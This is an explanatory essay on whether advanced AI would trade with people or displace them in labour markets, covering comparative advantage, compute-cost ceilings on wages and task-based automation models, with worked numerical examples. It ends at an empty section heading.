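# Would Advanced AI Trade with People or Displace Them? Economic Models of Automation and Machine Populations

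## What does it mean for a machine to replace a worker or to trade with one?

Automation is the use of machines to do work that people would otherwise do. Economists have argued about its effect on jobs and pay since the early nineteenth century, and for most of that time machines could do only some jobs. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the economically valuable work people do, including physical work through machines it controls, would remove that limit. A firm could then fill any role with a machine worker, an AI system with or without a robot body that can take a human worker's place. Some economists expect people to keep well-paid jobs even then, because people and machines would specialise and trade what they produce. Others expect wages to collapse while output soars.

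It matters a great deal whether advanced AI would trade with people or displace them. Korinek (2024) points out in *The Economics of Transformative AI* that human labour is currently the main limit on production, the main source of income for most people and the main use of working-age adults' time. Much of the disagreement over this question comes from models with different assumptions, but some comes from people using "replace", "trade" and "better off" in different senses.

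### How a market sets a wage

A production function is a formula for how much output an economy gets from given amounts of inputs. The Cobb-Douglas function, a standard textbook form, raises each input to a fixed power and multiplies the results. Take an economy that makes only bread, with K ovens and L workers, and let its daily output in loaves be

Y = 20 × K^0.5 × L^0.5

With 100 ovens and 100 workers, output is 2,000 loaves a day. The marginal product of labour is the extra output from one more worker, and for this formula it equals half the output per worker, or 10 loaves a day. In a competitive market that is also the wage, because an employer who paid less would lose staff to a rival who could profitably pay more, and one who paid more would lose money on the last person hired. The workers together earn 1,000 loaves and the oven owners get the other 1,000, so the labour share (the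 fraction of total income that goes to human work) is one half.

If the number of ovens rises to 400 and the number of workers stays the same, output doubles to 4,000 loaves and the wage doubles to 20, because each worker has more equipment. If the number of workers rises to 400 while the ovens stay at 100, output again reaches 4,000, but the wage falls to 5. With 400 of each, output is 8,000 and the wage is back at 10. This production function has constant returns to scale, which means that doubling every input doubles output. If doubling every input less than doubled output, returns would be diminishing.

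Pay follows the marginal product, the output that one more worker adds, which can move in the opposite direction from output per worker. The economist Wassily Leontief gave the example of a telephone exchange that handles the same number of calls while automatic switches replace its 1,500 operators. Calls per operator are highest when only one operator remains, but by then that operator adds almost nothing to the number of calls the exchange can handle.

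### Helping a worker and replacing one

Two inputs are complements when more of one raises the marginal product of the other, as ovens do for bakers. An extra baker is a substitute for the bakers already there. A machine can be a complement to some workers and a substitute for others. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, the economist Robin Hanson models an economy of many jobs in which doing one job better makes all the others more valuable. Computers therefore help the people in the remaining jobs when they improve at the jobs they already do, but compete with workers when they take over new ones.

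The elasticity of substitution measures how easily firms can replace one input with another. It is the percentage change in the ratio of the two inputs firms use when the inputs' relative price changes by one per cent. Suppose AI becomes one per cent cheaper relative to labour. If the elasticity is 2, firms use about two per cent more AI per worker, and AI's share of their spending on the two inputs rises. If it is 0.5, they use only about half a per cent more, and labour's share rises. Economists call inputs gross substitutes when the elasticity is above one and gross complements when it is below one. When it is exactly one, the production function is Cobb-Douglas and the spending shares stay constant as prices change, as *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) sets out for a model of developing economies.

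Cheaper AI can raise wages even when AI and labour are gross substitutes. In the model of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI raises the wage but lowers the labour share for a range of elasticities above one, because output grows faster than the wage. The paper's calibration falls within that range.

Replacement in the full sense is the extreme case, where the two inputs are perfect substitutes. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, defines AGI more narrowly, as AI that can do people's intellectual work, and assumes that capable robots follow soon after. He then writes output as

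Y = A × F(K, L + M)

where A is the level of technology, K is capital, L is human labour and M is machine workers. The plus sign carries the argument: an employer cares only about the total of L and M. Let 300 machine workers join the 100 people in the bread economy, with the ovens still at 100. Output doubles to 4,000 loaves, the human wage halves to 5, and the labour share drops from a half to an eighth. If the owners then build ovens until there are 400, the wage recovers to 10, but the labour share stays at an eighth. Nobody has lost a job at any point.

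### Job, wage, income, property

A forecast that people will "be fine" might therefore mean that they have jobs, that the jobs pay well, that they have high incomes whatever the source, or that they keep what they own, and one of these can be true when another is false.

People can keep their jobs even as machines drive down their wages. In *Organizing Intelligence*, a 2026 model of how firms combine people and AI, people can stay employed when AI is more productive at every task, because firms assign tasks according to the relative price of people and machines. Imagine a machine that does ten times as much bookkeeping in a day as a person and twice as much filing. If it rents for $100 a day, a person is the cheaper filing clerk at any daily wage below $50. If the rent falls to $10, the clerk has to accept less than $5 a day to remain cheaper.

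Wages can also fall while incomes rise. If the 100 people in the bread economy own all the ovens and all 300 machine workers, their wage drops from 10 loaves to 5, but their total income doubles from 20 loaves each to 40 (ignoring the cost of building the machines). Leontief saw something like this on a prosperous Iowa farm. Over fifty years of mechanisation, the family's wage income, valued at the going hourly rate, had barely risen and might have fallen, yet the family lived far better on the return from its machinery. The economist Timothy Taylor, who quotes the passage in Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016), objects that about 90% of the neighbours had left farming in the meantime. Leontief's example therefore shows only how a family that ended up owning the equipment fared.

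People can live well without jobs, as the upper classes of Victorian England did. Leontief also described the opposite case, a Paradise where machines supply everything but people starve because they earn no wages and have no other income to replace them.

Property is a separate matter because it depends on law and force as well as markets. Native Americans traded with European colonists for generations, often to the benefit of both sides, and still lost most of their land.

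### Three meanings of trade with AI

The most familiar arrangement is hiring, in which a firm pays for the services of AI that somebody else owns. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* treats AI as an input that firms buy anew each period from the international market. The payment goes to the AI's owner, and the AI itself is not a party to the transaction. The effect on a person's income depends on whether they are a customer, a competitor or a shareholder.

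People could also trade with AI systems that own things themselves. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives an example in which a person can make either a hamburger or a cat video with 10,000 joules, while an AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. The AI has an absolute advantage in both goods, meaning that it produces more of each from the same input. But to make one video, the AI gives up four hamburgers, while the person gives up only one. The value of the best alternative given up is the opportunity cost. The person has the lower opportunity cost for videos, and therefore a comparative advantage in making them. If the person trades one video for two of the AI's hamburgers, the person gets two hamburgers for 10,000 joules instead of 20,000, and the AI gets a video for 10 joules instead of 20.

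Both therefore gain from trading. However, the AI could make 2,000 hamburgers with the person's 10,000 joules if it had them, and the example assumes that it cannot take them.

In Hanson's model, investors who pay for a new machine worker can recover their money either by owning it or by lending to an autonomous machine that repays the debt from its wages. In both cases, the competitive wage is the same, and people's total income can rise quickly if they keep a constant fraction of capital.

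The trade-theory view of AI treats it as a foreign country, where machine workers have their own land and equipment and only goods and services cross the border. If the 300 machine workers of the bread economy lived in such a country with their own ovens, the 100 people at home would still have their 100 ovens. They could ignore trade if it offered them nothing and go on earning 10 loaves. In a single economy they don't have that option, because the owner of an oven can give their place at it to a machine. An argument that applies the gains from trade between nations to AI must therefore also assume that people would keep enough land and capital to fall back on.

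Even with that premise, the gains may be small. Korinek's objection concerns the terms of trade, meaning how much of the other side's goods you can get for your own. He argues that comparative advantage guarantees some benefit from exchange but does not determine how that benefit changes over time. In the hamburger example, the AI would trade at most four hamburgers for a video. If it learned to make a video using 6 joules, it would trade at most 1.2.

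### Ricardo, Simon and Leontief

David Ricardo set out the theory of comparative advantage in *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* in 1817. In the third edition, in 1821, he added a chapter called "On Machinery", the first rigorous statement of concern about machines, in which he withdrew his earlier opinion that labour-saving machines benefit every class.

His example is a capitalist with £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 goes on wages. Each year the workers produce food and necessaries worth £15,000, the capitalist consumes £2,000 as profit, and £13,000 is again available for wages. One year he sets half the men to building a machine. At the end of the year he has a machine worth £7,500 and food worth £7,500, so he is as rich as before. But after taking his £2,000 profit, he has only £5,500 left for wages, which is £7,500 less than before, and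 the workers that money supported become redundant. He has no reason to regret building the machine as long as it keeps up his £2,000 profit.

In Ricardo's model, wages come out of an existing stock of food, and building the machine runs that stock down, which is a different mechanism from the one in the bread economy. He thought the harm could pass because cheaper goods would let capitalists save more and hire again, and because inventions in practice arrive gradually. He also warned that a country that discouraged machinery would only drive its capital abroad.

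Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research who later won the Nobel prize in economics, was far more hopeful. In a 1960 essay quoted at length in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002), he predicted that machines would be technically able to perform every human function in organisations within much less than 25 years, but he expected people to keep working. If computers were a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at dictation, he reasoned, firms would employ a smaller proportion of bookkeepers and a larger proportion of stenographers. His argument covers which jobs people would do, but not how much they would be paid.

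He took up pay in a 1965 book, *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, and the economist Joshua Gans reconstructed the argument in Digitopoly's *An old result on automation and wages* (2019). Suppose a good sells for 1 and takes *a* units of labour and *b* units of capital to make. With wage *w* and interest rate *r*, competition ensures that

w × a + (1 + r) × b = 1

Suppose a unit of output requires *a* = 0.45 units of labour and *b* = 0.5 units of capital, and the interest rate is 10%. Capital then receives 0.55 of each unit of output, and the remaining 0.45 gives a wage of 1. If an invention cuts *b* to 0.4 and the interest rate doesn't change, capital receives 0.44 and the wage rises to about 1.24, so the whole gain goes to labour.

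Simon saw one exception to this result: a technique that used much less labour and more capital could make capital scarce and push interest rates up sharply. Machine workers fit that description fairly well. In the same example, a technique that needs no labour and 0.8 units of capital would cost only 0.88 at 10% interest, so investors would move into it until the return on capital reached 25% and the profit was gone. Capital in the old technique would then cost 0.625, leaving a wage of about 0.83. Whether automation raises pay therefore depends on how readily savers supply more capital. The economist Ben Moll made the same point in a comment on Gans's post, saying that he, Lukasz Rachel and Pascual Restrepo had overturned the result by assuming a less than perfectly elastic supply of capital.

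In a 1966 letter to The New York Review of Books, Simon observed that technology had moved workers out of farming and manufacturing but not out of the labour market, and that American unemployment was below 4%. He called automation a "bogeyman" that distracted people from real problems such as poverty and nuclear weapons.

Leontief disagreed, arguing in a 1982 essay, Scientific American's *The Distribution of Work and Income*, and again in a 1983 chapter that Fabius Maximus (2015) reprints, that computers were displacing mental work as engines had displaced muscle. He thought lower wages would only delay the process, much as feeding horses fewer oats might have delayed their replacement by tractors. He made an exception for creative imagination, and he proposed shorter working hours and income from outside the labour market. Unemployment did not rise steadily as he feared. The US rate was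 above 10% when the essay appeared, and Taylor counts several later periods at 5.5% or lower, though he grants that Leontief was right to expect wider inequality.

The machines Simon predicted did not arrive when he expected either. But as of late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they write most of the code at the leading AI laboratories. A manager assigning such a task can already compare the price of an agent with a worker's salary.

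## Does comparative advantage guarantee people work at a good wage?

Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage shows that both sides can gain from trade even when one is better at everything. Economists often cite it in response to the fear that AI will do every job better than people, because it implies that the superiority of machine workers would not by itself leave people with nothing to do. The arithmetic is correct, but whether the theory also implies a good wage depends on conditions that Ricardo stated fairly openly and that discussions of AI often skip.

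### England's cloth and Portugal's wine

In his chapter *On Foreign Trade*, Ricardo supposes that a unit of cloth takes 100 men a year's work in England and 90 in Portugal, and that a unit of wine takes 120 men in England and 80 in Portugal. Portugal needs fewer men for both goods. But the labour that makes a unit of cloth in England could instead make 100/120, or about 0.83, units of wine, while in Portugal it could make 90/80, or 1.125. England gives up less wine for each unit of cloth, so it has the comparative advantage in cloth, and Portugal has it in wine.

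If the two countries swap a unit of cloth for a unit of wine, England gets its wine for the labour of 100 men instead of 120, and Portugal gets its cloth for the labour of 80 instead of 90. Total output rises too. Without trade, 220 Englishmen and 170 Portuguese can make two units of each good, one in each country. If England makes only cloth and Portugal only wine, they make 2.2 units of cloth and 2.125 of wine. Any price between 0.83 and 1.125 units of wine for a unit of cloth leaves both countries better off.

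In the same example, English workers earn less than Portuguese workers at every possible price, because they are less productive at both jobs. If cloth trades one-for-one for wine, a year's work by 100 Englishmen buys a year's work by 80 Portuguese, so the English wage is 80% of the Portuguese wage. Across the range of possible prices, it runs from 67% to 90%. If Portugal learned to make each good with a tenth of the labour, the pattern of comparative advantage would stay the same, and the English wage would be between 6.7% and 9% of the Portuguese one. English workers could still buy as much cloth and wine as before, but they would be very poor by Portuguese standards.

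Ricardo knew that his result required capital and labour to stay where they were. If they could move, he wrote, English capitalists and the consumers of both countries would be better off if Portugal made both the wine and the cloth. Two units of each would take 340 men there, compared with 360 under specialisation and trade. He thought such a move unlikely because owners distrust foreign governments and dislike leaving home.

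Within a single economy, capital can move freely from one use to another. The owner of a bakery can sell the ovens and buy computer chips. Ricardo's theorem applies to people and AI only if each side has a fixed stock of resources and nobody can turn the resources that support one side into more of the other. Trading costs must also be small. In Ricardo's example, if the goods exchange one for one, shipping that used the labour of ten Portuguese men would cancel Portugal's whole gain. Finally, each side must be able to refuse a bargain and keep what it has.

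### A doctor and a gigaflop

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2024) accepted that AI may someday beat people at every task, but argued that the vast majority could still have well-paid jobs, many of them much like the jobs of 2024. He gave the example of a venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary but hires one anyway, because typing would take time away from making deals. AI is limited by compute, the computing capacity available at any moment, much as the venture capitalist is limited by time, and human brains don't use any compute.

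Smith's example in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, which he reposted in 2026, uses a gigaflop of compute as an illustrative unit. One gigaflop produces $1,000 of value by acting as the doctor in an hour's appointment, while a human doctor produces $200. But the same gigaflop could produce $2,000 as an electrical engineer. If the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient, they produce $2,200 together. If the AI sees the patient, they produce $1,000 plus whatever the doctor can add elsewhere, which Smith takes to be much less than $200. So the human keeps the appointment, even though the AI would produce five times as much value in it. Smith thought the pay could also be good, because a rich patient in a society with an income of $10 million per head would readily pay $2,000 for an appointment.

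The argument holds only if something limits AI without also limiting people. Smith complained in the repost that most readers thought he had promised plentiful jobs however good AI became, when he had said only that they were possible with such a limit. He suggested that the limit could be a shortage of compute or restrictions on the energy and land that data centres may use. A shortage of energy alone would not be enough, because people need energy too. He now presents the essay as a case for some legal limit on data centres, though perhaps not the hard cap that Senator Bernie Sanders advocates.

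### Letting wages adjust

In *Is AI Taking All the Jobs?*, the economist Josh Hendrickson (2026) argues that prices keep people in work. In his example, Adam can grow 8 carrots or 2 bananas, and Betty can grow 10 carrots or 5 bananas, so Adam should grow the carrots. An invention then makes Adam ten times better at growing both. He now has the absolute advantage, but he still gives up four carrots for each banana he grows, so he should go on growing carrots.

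Hendrickson then turns to firms that choose between people and AI. Let *w* be the hourly wage and *c* the price of a unit of compute. At task *j*, an hour of labour produces L(j) and a unit of compute produces A(j). A firm hires a person when

w / L(j) < c / A(j)

Hendrickson argues that people would still be the cheaper choice for some work even if AI improved at every task. Firms would want more compute and fewer workers, which would make compute more expensive relative to labour. Creating more AI agents would not prevent this, because every agent needs compute. He also expects that low wages would make it profitable to invent new work for people to do. But he concedes that wages might fall to subsistence, the lowest level on which a person can live, and that comparative advantage would then do people little good.

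Multiplying both sides of his condition by L(j) shows how far wages might have to fall:

w < c × L(j) / A(j)

The ratio L(j) / A(j) is the amount of compute needed to do what a person does in one hour at task j. A person's hourly wage at that task therefore cannot exceed the cost of that compute.

### The ceiling on the doctor's pay

In Smith's example, a gigaflop does $1,000 worth of doctoring in an hour and the human does $200 worth, so 0.2 gigaflops can replace her. When a gigaflop costs $2,000, replacing her costs $400, which is the ceiling on her wage. Her hour of care is worth only $200 to the patient, so the ceiling has no effect and a clinic could pay her up to $200.

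Suppose that chip factories expand the supply of compute until AI has done all the most valuable engineering, and the next gigaflop earns only $100. A clinic can then buy enough compute to do an hour of the doctor's work for $20, so it has no reason to pay her more than that.

| Price of a gigaflop | Cost of replacing her hour with AI | Most a clinic would pay her |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $400 | $200 |
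| $1,000 | $200 | $200 |
| $500 | $100 | $100 |
| $100 | $20 | $20 |

The doctor can keep her job in every row. How poor she is on $20 an hour depends on other prices, because cheap compute would also make much of what she buys cheaper. For example, an hour of care as good as her own would also cost her $20.

Better algorithms can lower the ceiling even if compute stays expensive. If an improved AI doctor needs only 0.01 gigaflops to replace her, the ceiling is $20 at the original price of $2,000 per gigaflop.

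Siqi Zhu's *Who Prices Cognitive Labor in the Age of Agents?* (2026) derives the same limit for mental work and estimates it in dollars. Zhu assumes that an H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, rents for $2 an hour and that a leading model needs one chip-hour to do an hour of senior professional work. If that work is as good as a person's, the person's wage cannot exceed $2 an hour. Other plausible assumptions give a ceiling of $1 to $10 an hour. For tasks simple enough for a small model, the ceiling is between 5 and 20 cents an hour.

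*Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) uses an observed rental price of $2.40 for the same chip, which would put Zhu's central figure at $2.40. If the price held steady and the compute needed for an hour's work halved every year, the ceiling would fall below 8 cents within five years. All of these figures depend on the chip-hour Zhu assumed for illustration. They apply only where AI output fully substitutes for human output, and they exclude whatever customers pay for trust, legal accountability or a person's physical presence. Zhu concludes that Ricardo's comparative advantage "determines allocation, not price".

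### Would demand keep compute expensive?

Soon after the essay appeared, a commenter asked Smith what would be left of his argument if the price of AI fell the way the prices of microchips and solar panels have. Smith replied that no amount of abundance could make comparative advantage irrelevant. He argued that more AI makes society richer and a richer society wants more from AI, so the opportunity cost of using AI for minor jobs keeps rising "without limit".

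This reply confuses the total value of the world's compute with the value of one more unit. The ceiling on wages depends on the value of one more unit, which can fall even while total spending on compute rises sharply.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo 2025) models an economy where AGI can do all work and compute grows without bound. The price of compute falls steadily while a shortage of compute holds automation back, then levels off above zero. By then compute can do everything that growth depends on, so doubling it roughly doubles output, and society has twice as much to spend on twice as much compute. Smith is therefore right that the price does not fall to zero, but it does not rise either, and the wage stays below a fixed ceiling while output keeps growing.

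Smith's reply holds up better in an extension of the model where AI also does scientific research. Technology then keeps improving, each unit of compute produces more and more, and Restrepo's equations imply that the price of compute and human wages rise too. This result depends on Restrepo's assumption that the amount of compute required to replace a person eventually stops shrinking. Even then, labour's share of total income goes to zero.

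A May 2026 article at Econlib argues that compute may stop getting cheaper. The cost of running a system as capable as GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, fell 280-fold in two years. But the article calculates that chips have only about a 140-fold improvement in density left, because the gates on current chips are about 48 nanometres apart and a carbon atom is 0.34 nanometres wide. That figure compares lengths, but chips are laid out in two dimensions, so the same shrinkage would fit about 20,000 times as many transistors into a given area. The size of an atom also doesn't stop anyone from building more chips. The article's point that data centres will always need land, capital and electricity is more convincing.

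Smith later pointed readers to *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. In their model, wages stay high while labour is scarce relative to capital, then drop steeply once automation passes a threshold. Smith summarised the result as a sudden but incomplete collapse in wages, which is hard to reconcile with the "high-paying" in his title.

### Trading with a very large partner

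Restrepo also explains why people and AI would not specialise in different tasks. If AI did one set of tasks and people did the rest, the output of AI's tasks would grow with compute while the output of people's tasks stayed fixed. If growth requires both, some of the new compute is better used on the human tasks. This is consistent with Ricardo's example, which requires only one of the two countries to specialise. When one country is very large, it makes both goods and sets their relative price.

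Ricardo's example can show what this does to wages. If Portugal had 17 million workers instead of 170, England's 220 workers could not come close to supplying all its cloth. Portugal would make most of its own, and a unit of cloth would sell for 1.125 units of wine, the amount Portugal gives up to make it. That is the best price England could get, and it would receive the entire gain from trade. Yet an English worker would earn 90% of the Portuguese wage, because any buyer of cloth could hire 90 Portuguese workers instead of 100 English ones. The English wage would be no higher if English workers were scarcer or bargained harder.

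If machine workers replace the Portuguese, the wage equals its ceiling. Once clinics employ both people and AI for the same kind of appointment, competition sets the wage of the doctor in Smith's example at $20 an hour when a gigaflop costs $100.

### Spoiled goods, hand-offs and supervision

In March 2024 the blogger Steve Newman answered Smith with *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*. One of his objections is that most jobs use something valuable besides labour, and a worse worker wastes more of it. For that reason, he would not want a human surgeon if an AI surgeon had a higher success rate.

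Suppose accidents cost a delivery firm $30 an hour with a human driver and $5 with an AI driver that costs $20 an hour to run. The AI costs $25 an hour in total, so a human would be too expensive even if they worked for nothing. This cannot happen in Ricardo's example, where labour is the only input and slow workers cause no damage. One of Newman's readers replied that AI would be in too much demand for fusion research and curing disease to drive vans cheaply. If an AI driver cost $200 an hour to run, the firm would pay a human up to $175, but that depends on compute staying expensive.

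Newman also pointed out that an AI could often finish a job in less time than it takes to explain it to a person. Suppose AI does the first and last steps of a three-step job, and the middle step costs $5 if a person does it or $8 if AI does. If each hand-off between them takes $2 worth of time, the two hand-offs raise the cost of using the person to $9, so the AI gets the step. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) similarly proves that, however great a person's advantage at one step, a firm minimises its costs by giving that step to AI under some conditions in the neighbouring steps.

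The need for supervision can raise wages for as long as people have to catch AI's mistakes. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) counts the hours people spend reviewing and correcting AI's output as part of the cost of using it for a task. If $20 of compute replaces an hour of work but somebody on the same wage must spend 15 minutes checking the result, the ceiling on wages rises from $20 to about $27 an hour. With 45 minutes of checking, it rises to $80.

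Newman also doubted that people could retrain as fast as their comparative advantage moved. Smith had already conceded this, imagining that medicine might pass from people to AI and back within ten years, by which time the medical schools would have declined. Ricardo noted that a big enough improvement in English wine-making could lead England and Portugal to swap industries entirely.

### Could the resources that support people make more AI instead?

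Newman's central question, in emails he published as *Conversation with Noah Smith*, was why a planetary ruler who cared only about wealth would spend anything on feeding and housing people when the same resources could build chip factories and solar panels. This challenges Ricardo's assumption that resources stay where they are.

Smith agreed that comparative advantage needs a constraint specific to AI, and said that whether such a constraint would last depends on technology. He cited Rock's law, which says that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, as a hint that it might. Newman replied that if the next generation of factories became too expensive, firms could keep building the previous one, and Smith agreed.

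By the end, Smith and Newman agreed on almost everything. People would have plenty of work if nature limited the number of AIs, or if governments did, for instance by restricting electricity to data centres. If governments shared out the wealth instead, people would not need jobs. Without any of these, a large part of humanity could become destitute, although Smith added that this would happen only if AI replaced human skills across the board. They still disagreed on an engineering question that Ricardo's theorem cannot settle, which is whether nature will seriously limit the number of AIs. Newman, unlike Smith, said he did not expect it to.

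### Work that does not pay enough

Charles Dillon's *On comparative advantage and AGI* argues that the principle of comparative advantage holds in practically every circumstance but is a distraction, because it determines who does which task, and wages can fall to zero while it holds. The paper points out that about 20% of people in Africa are undernourished and 78% cannot afford a healthy diet, although every one of them has a comparative advantage in something. These figures show that people can have a comparative advantage and still go hungry, though they are not evidence that rich trading partners make people poor.

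In *What About The Horses?*, Maxwell Tabarrok (2025) concedes that higher wages are not guaranteed, but he expects them. His first reason is that people and AI are not perfect substitutes. If they were, an AI that could do the work of ten software engineers would also have to do the work of exactly ten mechanics and ten piano teachers. Even workers with more and less education have an elasticity of substitution of just under 2, and he thinks AI differs from people far more than people differ from each other. He argues that more AI would therefore raise each person's output, because people could take on other tasks and free AI for what it does best. But he admits that the price of what people make might fall by more than their output rises, which would lower their wages.

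AI's uneven ability across tasks protects wages only partly, because the cost of running AI limits what people can earn at every task it can do. Tabarrok imagines an AI worth 1,000 software engineers but only two economists. If it costs $100 an hour to run, nobody will pay a human engineer more than 10 cents an hour or a human economist more than $50. People would crowd into economics, but they could earn no more than $50 an hour there, and that limit would fall whenever AI got cheaper.

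Tabarrok puts more weight on new technology, which he expects to make workers more productive, as it has in the past. He also expects growth in capital to raise wages, and the owners of AI to spend their gains on things that people make. He may be right, but a forecast of high wages has to depend on these effects, which are separate from comparative advantage.

Ricardo's principle establishes that hiring people is profitable at some wage, provided people can trade cheaply, keep their resources and don't spoil more than they produce. It does not establish that anyone would accept that wage. In the model in *Organizing Intelligence*, people who are good enough at coordinating the work of others can earn more than an AI that far exceeds them in every domain. But as AI improves along the path the paper plots, people whose strength is production leave employment. The coordinators keep their jobs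 and still earn more than they could elsewhere, though their wages fall as well.

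## Why has automation raised wages so far, and when would it lower them?

Machines have been taking over human work for more than two centuries, while wages in industrial countries have risen many times over. Comparative advantage does not determine how high wages will be, so economists explain the rise with task models, in which production requires many tasks, each done by people or machines. In these models automation can also lower wages, and the decline can start well before machines can do every task.

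### Zeira's model and the weak links

In 1998 the economist Joseph Zeira described automation as capital taking over tasks that labour used to do. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, give a simple version. A task that machines cannot do takes one unit of labour, and a task that they can do takes one unit of capital instead. If each task accounts for a fixed share of spending, output is

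Y = A × K^b × L^(1−b)

where b is the share of tasks that machines do. This is the Cobb-Douglas function of the bread economy, where b was a half.

Capital's share of income in this model equals b, the share of tasks done by machines, so the labour share should fall as automation spreads. Growth should also speed up. If technology improves by 1% a year, output per person grows by 1% / (1−b), which is 1.5% a year when machines do a third of the tasks and 2% when they do half. But for most of the twentieth century, growth and the labour share in the United States were both fairly stable while machines took over new tasks.

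Aghion and colleagues fix this by making the elasticity of substitution between tasks less than one. The tasks are then gross complements, so the scarcest ones limit total output. A restaurant that cooks twice as fast but serves at the old speed gains very little. When machines make some tasks cheaper, buyers do not want proportionally more of them, so spending shifts towards the slow tasks that people still do. Economists call this pattern Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in 1967. Farming, for example, has become highly mechanised, and its share of national income has shrunk towards zero.

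In one of their simulations, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. The share of tasks left to people approaches zero, but labour still ends up with about two-thirds of income. They credit Pascual Restrepo with showing that this result fails if automation moves too fast relative to investment.

### One worker and four machines

Suppose an economy has 4 units of capital, 1 unit of labour and an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5. With that elasticity, output equals one divided by the average of 1/y across all tasks, where y is the quantity of each task. The tasks done in the smallest quantities therefore affect output most. The average speed of a journey with equally long stages is calculated the same way, so it depends most on the slowest stages.

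Firms spread capital evenly over the automated tasks, which gives each one K/b, and spread labour evenly over the others, which gives each one L/(1−b). Output is therefore

Y = 1 / (b²/K + (1−b)²/L) = 1 / (b²/4 + (1−b)²)

The wage is the marginal product of labour, which with one unit of labour works out as

w = Y² × (1−b)²

| Share of tasks machines do (b) | Capital on each automated task | Labour on each human task | Output | Wage | Labour share |
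|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 0.2 | 20.0 | 1.3 | 1.54 | 1.51 | 98% |
| 0.4 | 10.0 | 1.7 | 2.50 | 2.25 | 90% |
| 0.6 | 6.7 | 2.5 | 4.00 | 2.56 | 64% |
| 0.7 | 5.7 | 3.3 | 4.71 | 1.99 | 42% |
| 0.8 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.00 | 1.00 | 20% |

At first, automation has the same effect as making people better at their work. When machines do half the tasks, a worker can spend twice as long on each of the others, and only half as many tasks are left to limit output. In the output formula, one worker then counts as four. Automation has the opposite effect on capital, because the same machines are spread over more tasks. Aghion and colleagues describe automation as labour-augmenting and capital-depleting. They found this surprising because one might expect automation to work like an improvement in capital, as it does when tasks are gross substitutes.

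Automation raises the wage by increasing output, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable (the productivity effect). It also lowers the wage by crowding people into fewer tasks, where their work becomes less scarce (the displacement effect). As the machines' share of tasks, b, goes from 0.4 to 0.6, output rises by 60%. That alone would multiply the wage by 2.56, but crowding multiplies it by 0.44, so the wage rises by only 14%. As b goes from 0.6 to 0.8, output rises by just 25% and crowding cuts the wage to a quarter of what it would otherwise be, so the wage falls by 61%. The wage peaks at about 2.62, when machines do 55% of the tasks, while output keeps rising until they do 80%.

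### When a worker is worth one more machine

When b reaches 0.8, every task gets five units of either capital or labour, and labour is no longer the scarcer of the two. Suppose machines can then do 90% of tasks. If all workers stayed in the other 10%, each of those tasks would get 10 units of labour, while each automated task would get only 4.4 units of capital. Firms do better by moving half of the labour back to tasks that machines can also do, so that every task again gets five units. One more worker now adds as much output as one more machine. People and capital are now perfect substitutes at the margin, although the tasks are still strong complements. The wage stays at 1 however many more tasks machines become able to do.

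This threshold comes where capital per automated task, K/b, equals labour per human task, L/(1−b). Solving for b gives

b = K / (K + L)

The elasticity of substitution affects how suddenly wages fall, although *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* points out that it does not appear in the formula. In one of the paper's examples, with ten units of capital per worker and an elasticity of 0.2, wages rise until machines do about 80% of tasks, then fall by about 85% before the threshold at 91%.

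Raising capital from 4 units to 9 raises the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9, and the wage at b = 0.8 from 1.00 to 3.24. Better machines have the same effect, since 4 machines that work twice as fast count as 8.

In the model, growth in capital also explains why wages have risen so far. Suppose machines go from doing 60% of tasks to doing 70%. With capital fixed at 4, the wage falls from 2.56 to 1.99. If capital instead grows to 9, the wage rises to 4.31, and the labour share falls only from 64% to 62%. Two centuries of automation could therefore raise pay because investment kept labour scarce relative to machines.

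The cost of replacing a person with AI limits pay only above the threshold, where some people do the same tasks as machines. Because workers can move between tasks, the limit then applies to everyone. Below the threshold, people do only tasks that machines cannot do, so the limit does not affect them.

### When investment works against wages

In the worked example, technology alone decides which tasks machines can do. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, drop that assumption. In one of their models, machines could do all human work from the start but cost too much. As capital accumulates, wages rise, and eventually replacing people becomes profitable. This happens once

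K/L > (1/θ) × α/(1−α)

where θ is the number of workers that one unit of capital can replace and α is the share of income that goes to equipment. If a robot that replaces one worker costs 20 units of capital and α is a third, firms start building robots when capital per worker passes 10. If the robot costs half as much, they start at 5. After that point, further investment no longer raises wages. Trammell and Korinek conclude that if anyone can build such machines at any price, rising wages will eventually make them profitable, even if AI improves slowly.

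Robots can also lower wages by drawing equipment away from people. Suppose the owners in the bread economy, with its 100 workers and 100 ovens, can turn an oven into a robot that makes 20 loaves a day by itself. One more oven used by people adds only 10 loaves, so the owners convert ovens until 25 are left, when one more would also add 20. Output rises from 2,000 loaves a day to 2,500, but the wage falls from 10 loaves to 5 because four workers now share each oven. Trammell and Korinek call this kind of progress labour-depleting.

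Scarce human tasks may also attract automation. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which capital becomes more productive as firms gather data. When tasks are complements in this model, the economy produces more of the tasks on which data are scarce, including those that people do, and wages stagnate in the long run. The bottlenecks that protect pay in the simpler model therefore generate training data. The extent of this effect depends on whether doing a job leaves records that a machine can learn from, as answering customers' emails does more than calming a frightened child.

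### Four scenarios for reaching AGI

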